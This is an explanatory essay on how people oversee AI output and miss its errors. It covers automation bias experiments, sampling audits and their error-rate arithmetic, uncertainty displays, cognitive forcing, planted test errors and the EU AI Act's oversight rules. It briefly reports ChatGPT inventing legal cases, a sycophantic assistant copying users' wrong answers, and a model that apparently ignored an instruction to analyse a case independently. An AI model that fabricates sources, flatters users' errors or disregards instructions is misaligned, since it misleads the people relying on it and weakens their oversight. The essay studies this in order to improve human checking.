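Judging whether a decision supports an argument takes legal training, but a simple search can show that the decision doesn't exist. By the lawyers' own accounts, all three reasons for a miss contributed. LoDuca did not read the cited decisions. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, which was a weak check. He also looked for a decision and couldn't find it, but despite this evidence of an error, he deferred to the chatbot and assumed that the decision was unpublished or hard to access.

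Schwartz told the court that he had not thought ChatGPT could make up cases. That belief may have led him to miss the error, but one case can't establish the cause. He gave this explanation when he faced a penalty and had a reason to present the error as an honest misunderstanding. Nobody knows what he would have done if he had trusted ChatGPT less, or how many other lawyers with the same belief looked up their citations and caught made-up ones. His mistaken belief was also about the task he had given ChatGPT, so the case is no evidence that success on a different, harder task misled him.

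Professional reviewers also miss elementary errors made by people. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* reports that models used to check published cancer guidelines flagged mathematically invalid scoring formulas and wrong definitions of cancer stages that human reviewers had missed. Reviewers may therefore miss simple errors in AI-assisted documents for the same reasons they miss them in other documents, such as haste or the assumption that a colleague has already checked.

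### What people believed before they checked

To link these misses to impressive benchmark results, researchers would need to know what people believed about the system before checking its work, which few of the experiments measured. Zhou and colleagues reported how hard people thought the questions were, but not how accurate they expected the models to be. Recchia and colleagues gave everyone the same description of the AI's accuracy, so they could not compare people with high and low expectations.

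Shaw and Nave asked people how much they trusted AI, and those who reported more trust had followed the faulty chatbot more often. But the question came after the puzzles, so some people might have reported more trust because they had followed the chatbot and felt confident about the result.

A week before the task, Beck and colleagues asked 1,230 of their participants six questions about their attitudes toward AI and automation, in what seemed to be an unrelated survey. Those who liked AI less caught more errors and were more accurate overall. The participants who had not taken the survey performed about as well as those who liked AI most.

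However, the people who disliked AI also rejected more correct suggestions. Rejecting more suggestions overall helps when four of seven are wrong, but not when errors are rare. In an invented example, skeptics reject 75% of wrong suggestions and 30% of right ones, while enthusiasts reject 65% and 20%. If four of seven suggestions are wrong, skeptics make the correct decision 73% of the time and enthusiasts 71%. If only 2% are wrong, skeptics still catch more errors, but they reject so many more right suggestions that they make the correct decision only 70% of the time, compared with 80% for enthusiasts.

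A person's general attitude to AI is different from the error rate they expect of it. Someone may dislike AI because it threatens their job and still expect it to copy numbers perfectly.

The researchers randomly varied whether the system's first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how many errors participants caught in the next seven tables. If three wrong answers in a row on the same task don't make people check more carefully, a report about a mathematical proof seems unlikely to make them less careful.

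Beck and colleagues offer two interpretations of this result. Participants' beliefs about AI may have been too firm for three answers to change, or participants may have judged every table afresh. If their beliefs were that firm, years of headlines could have helped to form them, and an experiment lasting a few minutes would not detect that influence. If they judged every table afresh, beliefs would matter little once a person was looking at an output. Beliefs could still affect how many outputs an overseer opens, but this experiment could not measure that because participants had to give a verdict on every table.

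## Ways to keep an overseer's trust in line with actual error rates

Employers can't stop their staff from reading about impressive benchmark results, so most remedies aim to keep overseers who have seen those results from missing errors. Some give overseers a measured error rate to replace their own guess. Others change the work so that catching an error depends less on what the overseer believes about the model.

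### Sampling finished work

The most direct way to correct a mistaken belief about a system's error rate is to measure it. In a *sampling audit*, someone checks a random sample of the system's finished work against the right answers and counts the mistakes. For simple tasks, the auditor needs little expertise but does need the source, such as the original invoice, because a wrong total can look as plausible as a right one.

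The audit sample has to be random because people who choose what to audit may skip tasks that look too easy to need checking. That is risky with AI systems because leading ones still fail at some seemingly simple tasks, as Bengio and colleagues note.

If the true error rate is e and the auditor notices every mistake, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. When that chance is below 5%, an error rate as high as e is hard to reconcile with a clean sample, so the auditor can rule it out with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − e)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for e gives approximately

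e = 3 / n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. An auditor who wants to claim an error rate below 1% therefore needs about 300 checks without a single mistake. The limit rises quickly if the sample contains any errors.

| Outputs checked | Upper limit if none are wrong | If one is wrong | If two are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
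| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

These are upper limits, not estimates. A system that never fails would also pass all 300 checks, and one that fails 0.2% of the time would quite often pass them too.

Auditors miss errors too. If they notice a share d of the mistakes they look at, the upper limit on the error rate after n clean checks becomes 3 / (n × d). So 300 clean checks by someone who catches 80% of errors support a limit of 1.25%, rather than 1%.

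That figure is also the break-even rate in the earlier example where a check costs $1 and a missed error costs $100. Showing that the error rate is low enough to stop checking would therefore cost $300. In general, if a check costs k and a missed error costs L, the break-even rate is k / (d × L), so the auditor needs 3L / k clean checks, which cost 3L in total. The evidence needed to stop checking costs as much as three missed errors, whatever a single check costs. That is worth paying for a firm that processes thousands of invoices a week, but an office that does the job 50 times a year may as well check everything.

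An audit also goes out of date. It describes one model, at one setting, doing one mixture of work, and a supplier can change the model overnight. To guard against this, a firm can keep checking a few outputs at random. Checking 20 a week would take 15 weeks to reach 300, but if the error rate suddenly rose to 10%, the firm would have an 88% chance of finding at least one mistake in the first week.

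### How a pooled sample can hide one bad task

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs a month. Of these, 9,900 are readings of typed invoices, all correct, and 100 are stock counts from photographs, 20 of them wrong. The overall error rate is 0.2%, and a random sample of 300 outputs has about a 54% chance of containing no errors. A manager who saw such a sample would correctly conclude that fewer than 1% of outputs are wrong, but might then stop checking the stock counts, a fifth of which are wrong.

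The sample would include only about three photographs. Even if those three checks found no errors, they couldn't rule out any error rate below 63%, so the audit would give the manager almost no information about stock counts.

The remedy is to check a separate sample for each type of task. In this example, the manager could check all 100 photographs. But with ten common types of task, claiming an error rate below 1% for each takes about 3,000 checks that find no errors, instead of 300. And if a firm audits 20 types whose true error rate is exactly 1%, about one will pass by luck.

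Someone also has to decide how to divide tasks into types. Broad types such as "accounts" can hide a weakness, while narrow ones may never produce 300 outputs. The failure rates described earlier suggest separating image tasks from text tasks, and work done at low reasoning effort from work done at high effort. Sorting tasks by how hard people find them is less reliable, at least when comparing different kinds of task.

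### Showing accuracy for each task

An audit corrects an overseer's belief only if the overseer sees the result. A display beside each output could show, for example, that the system got 2 of the last 600 invoice totals and 11 of the last 80 stock counts wrong. An overseer who had trusted the system with invoices because it could write a proof would then be able to use its error rate on invoices instead.

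Such a figure would probably change behaviour. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, people's decisions about whether to let the assistant answer depended mainly on how accurate they thought it was, and less on their confidence in their own ability. People seemed to learn slowly from single answers, so they might correct their estimates faster if shown a record of 600 answers, although they could also discount it.

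People do not seem to learn how good a system is by using it without being told the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received no such feedback did not significantly adjust their reliance on a language model's advice to its actual ability. Feedback helped, but even then reliance fell to around chance only among people who were already very confident in their own answer and had learned that the model was consistently unhelpful. More reassuringly, there was little sign that people relied on the model more with continued use.

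Displaying accuracy rates has two weaknesses. People may rely much more on their own experience than on the stated rate, as some of the visual-search studies found. An accurate rate can also make people less attentive. An overseer who correctly believes that 99.7% of totals are right still has to find the other 0.3%, and the display doesn't show which totals are wrong.

A developer could also report consistency scores beside peak scores, such as the pass^4 of 66% beside the pass@4 of 99.99% in the earlier example. This could stop an overseer from treating a headline result as evidence of dependable routine work, an inference that few other methods address directly. The argument for it is based on arithmetic rather than trials with overseers, and people could misread the stricter score. Someone who sees 66% may think that a third of single answers are wrong, when the true figure is a tenth.

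### Displaying a model's uncertainty

An overseer could use a model's stated uncertainty to decide which outputs to check. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that the model marks 100 outputs as uncertain, including 16 of the wrong ones. The error rate is then 16% among the marked outputs and 0.4% among the rest. An overseer who catches 80% of the errors in the outputs they check would catch about 13 errors by checking only the marked 100. If the marks were no better than chance, the same 100 checks would catch fewer than two.

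*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested whether uncertainty estimates help people who use a language model to answer medical questions. One group saw no estimates. The others saw estimates for the whole answer, for relations within it, or for individual tokens (words or parts of words). People without the estimates got 65.7% of the questions right, and the other groups got between 61.7% and 64.8%. These differences were not significant, and the groups also did not differ significantly in how long they took or in what they thought of the system.

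One possible reason is that models are often overconfident, so their uncertainty estimates may have led participants to check the wrong things. Another is that the questions were deliberately hard. One participant reported carefully verifying information through web searches and being very confident in the final answers, but got only half of them right. Overseers of simple tasks can usually recognise an error once they look, so good uncertainty estimates might help them more.

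Showing overseers a model's internal confidence could help, since in the study by Steyvers and colleagues it was a better guide than people's judgements to whether the model's answers were correct. But software that estimates uncertainty by asking a model the same question several times and comparing the answers would rate consistent mistakes, like most of GPT-6.2 Astra's, as safe.

### Training on real failures

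Letting people experience a few of a system's mistakes may work better than only telling them that it makes mistakes. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared the two approaches with 24 engineering students, one of whom was later excluded. The students supervised the same kind of simulated spacecraft as those in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and then offered a diagnosis. All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. In practice sessions, half of them also saw the aid miss two of ten faults, while it worked perfectly for the other half.

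In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. The table shows how many students made each kind of mistake.

| What went wrong | Warned only | Warned and shown missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| First fault that the aid missed | 80% failed to notice | 18% failed to notice |
| Second fault that the aid missed | 22% failed to notice | 18% failed to notice |
| Wrong diagnosis at the end | about 74% accepted it | about 74% accepted it |

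Experiencing missed faults in training had a large effect on how students handled the first one afterwards. These students also looked up more information while nothing seemed wrong, about 19 items a minute compared with 14 for students who had only been warned. By the second missed fault, the gap between the groups had almost closed, because the warned students had learned the same thing from a real failure during the task.

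The training did not help students catch the wrong diagnosis. Both groups had checked about 60% of the information needed to verify each diagnosis, and most students in each group then followed a false one. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper that found the reverse pattern. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but were no more watchful when the aid raised no alarm.

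Each kind of experience seems to have taught people, reasonably, to distrust only one function of the aid. An editor who has practised on lists that omit misspelt names, for example, may learn to look for omissions but still accept a "correction" that introduces a mistake. Overseers would need examples of every main kind of failure, and nobody has a complete list of those for a language model. The second experiment had so few students, though, that it could easily have missed a modest effect on diagnoses.

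Examples of failures can also lower trust too far. Parents who saw only a chatbot's strangest failures turned away from a tool that was mostly useful. Trainers could limit this by stating how often the model makes each kind of mistake on the overseer's own tasks. They would also have to update the examples as models improve.

Recent courses on using language models have had partial success. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Sixty people ranked items by how useful they would be for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant, both before and after training in how to prompt it. After the training, the assistant's advice copied people's wrong rankings less often, but mistakes still spread between person and model. In *Teaching Students to Question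 the Machine* (2026), a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils used a language model for a science task, at least in the short term. Neither study shows that trained people catch more of a model's simple errors, or that the benefit lasts for months.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

*Cognitive forcing* designs make people think before they can accept an answer, for example by requiring them to commit to their own answer first. Even an overseer who believes that the model never miscounts will probably notice when it reports five mugs if they have already counted four.

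*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes an influential test by Buçinca and colleagues. People looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion with an explanation, while others had to choose an ingredient before seeing the suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it.

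When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its suggestion and explanation followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the forcing designs. The first group chose the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% in the forcing designs. People who had no AI were right on 49% of the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. Across all the questions, whether the AI was right or wrong, the forcing designs made no difference to accuracy. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so there is no clear evidence that deciding first works better than the other two. People also tended to dislike the designs that most reduced over-reliance.

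Trials with language models have been less encouraging. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see a model's opinion of a difficult case either before or after forming their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% and those who decided first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians using ordinary reference sources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient, those who decided first scored significantly lower, by about nine points.

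That result is not strong evidence against deciding first as a way to catch errors. The model alone did at least as well as either group, so clinicians gained more by moving towards its answers than by resisting them, and the trial did not separate the cases where the model was wrong. An overseer of simple tasks is in a different position, because their own answer is usually right.

Clinicians who decided first then pasted their answers into the conversation. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but they saw signs in the transcripts that it had not done so. The survival-ranking study found the same problem. Because a second opinion that starts from the first is a weaker check, overseers who decide first should keep their answer out of the model's view.

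Other forms of forcing have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of the three forcing designs tested reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five office projects, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving a verdict, some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who considered changes, but neither group differed significantly from people who did nothing extra. Participants thought the question about changes was more helpful, which suggests that employers shouldn't choose between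 such designs by asking staff which they prefer.

The paper's adjusted analysis ranks the group that looked for assumptions last in accuracy instead of first. But it also reverses which projects were hardest, so it may have counted wrong verdicts as right ones. If it did, looking for assumptions led to more accurate verdicts than doing nothing.

The main drawback of having overseers answer before they see the model's answer is that they have to do the task themselves. Counting mugs takes seconds, but an overseer who has to write a summary before reading the model's saves no time by using the model. One compromise is to have overseers answer first for only a random share of outputs. Those outputs would also serve as an audit in which the model's answers don't influence the overseers' own.

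### Making answers cheaper to check

When checks are cheaper, an overseer's decision to check depends less on their estimate of the error rate. In the earlier example, a $3 check stopped being worthwhile when the estimate fell from 2% to 1%. If a better tool cuts the cost to 50 cents, the break-even rate falls from 1.5% to 0.25%, and the overseer keeps checking at either estimate.

Simple software features can make a model's work easier to check. They can add up an invoice again, highlight the cell that a number came from, or show a photograph beside the count taken from it. This would help people catch mistakes like the miscopied numbers that participants missed in the experiment by Beck and colleagues.

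Explanations are a less reliable way to make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the task. An explanation as long as the original problem gives the overseer more to read without helping them find the mistake faster.

Citations can make a wrong answer more convincing, even though they should make answers easier to verify. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. After answering, they saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

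In 48 cases, a physician was right at first and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no source supported the system's answer, but in only eight of the 23 where they judged that at least one did. Apparent support helped when the physician was wrong at first and the system was right. Physicians then switched to the right answer in 93 of 121 cases with apparent support, compared with 17 of 50 without it.

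The physicians had good reason to be swayed. In the 144 cases where exactly one party was right and a source seemed to support the system, the system was right in 121, or 84%. Physicians ended up right in 101 of the 144, so they would have done better by always deferring. Chanda and colleagues did not randomise whether sources seemed supportive, and some physicians may have judged a source more favourably because the answer had already persuaded them. The numbers for wrong answers are also small.

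When an overseer checks simple tasks, a link to a genuine invoice can make a wrong total look verified before anyone has compared the two. A tool that shows the figures side by side is better at preventing this than one that only supplies a link. The surest option is to have a separate program do the check, as with the Riemann proof, but that works only where software can establish the right answer.

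### Planting known errors

Airport security uses *threat image projection*, in which the X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the image of an ordinary bag and then shows whether the screener spotted it. An employer could do the same with AI output by putting wrong totals into a few correct invoices. The results would measure how well the overseer checks, and the practice may also keep the overseer alert, whatever they believe about the model.

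Suppose an employer plants 50 errors among the outputs that an overseer opens, and the overseer reports 40 of them. The estimated detection rate is 80%, though with so few planted errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. If the overseer also reported 12 real errors, the opened outputs probably contained about 12 / 0.8 = 15, so the overseer missed about three. If the employer instead plants errors among all the outputs, including those the overseer never opens, the fraction reported estimates the share checked multiplied by the detection rate. The missed-errors formula uses this product to calculate how many errors pass.

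Planted errors give a good estimate of how many real errors a reviewer misses only if they resemble the real ones. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82% of miscopied numbers but only 31% of numbers that broke the accounting rules. Say a reviewer with those catch rates found 12 real errors, all of which broke the accounting rules. An employer who had planted miscopied numbers would estimate that the reviewer had missed about three more, when the true number would be about 27. The best planted errors are copies of mistakes that an audit has already found in the same work.

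Planted errors might sustain attention because they make errors less rare. If 1,000 outputs contain ten real errors, planting 40 more raises the rate from 1% to 5%, which should weaken the prevalence effect described earlier. The one remedy that worked for Wolfe and colleagues was similar. They interrupted long stretches in which targets were rare with short bursts in which targets were common and people got immediate feedback. The benefit carried over into the stretches that followed, but false alarms rose too. The participants were searching pictures, and planted mistakes in a language model's prose may be less effective because they vary more.

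Planting errors in a model's work has practical drawbacks. Someone has to create the errors, record them, and remove every one before the work goes out. Overseers spend time on mistakes the model did not make, and they may resent the test. They also need to learn afterwards which errors were planted. Otherwise they will think the model is worse than it is and trust it too little.

### What EU law requires

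The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a *high-risk* AI system effectively while it is in use, according to the current official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The provider, the company that develops the system, must supply it in a way that enables overseers to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, which the article calls automation bias.

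As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law, or in their safety components. A type of system already lawfully on the market by the relevant date can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly.

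The delay does not apply to Article 4, which requires providers and *deployers* (organisations that use AI systems) to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. As amended, Article 4 does not require them to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that it will achieve much. The article requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, not to reduce it. The experiments on training suggest that awareness alone may not be enough, since the students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had all heard that the aid could fail.

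Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the duty falls on the wrong party, or on only one of the right ones. Automation bias arises where people use a system, and its causes include workload, motivation and how an organisation arranges the job, which the provider doesn't control. Deployers have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, but the specific duty about automation bias is the provider's. Enforcement would also be difficult, because to prove that an overseer relied too much on a system, a regulator has to know what the right decision was, and for many high-risk decisions nobody does. That objection is weaker for simple tasks, where an audit or a planted error can establish the right answer.

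One proposal is that the technical standards now being prepared for the EU AI Act should refer to current research on automation bias. A standard could go further and require providers to publish error rates for each type of task, or require deployers to measure how often overseers catch errors. Article 14 of the Act mentions neither requirement.

The article has one concrete rule about checking. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration, border and asylum uses. Two people who each catch 80% of errors would together catch 96% if their misses were independent. But in the flight-simulator study of two-person crews, adding a second person reduced neither kind of error, so checking separately may matter more than the number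 of people who check.

These rules would cover few of the overseers described so far. The Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, and a tool that reads invoices would not normally be one of them.
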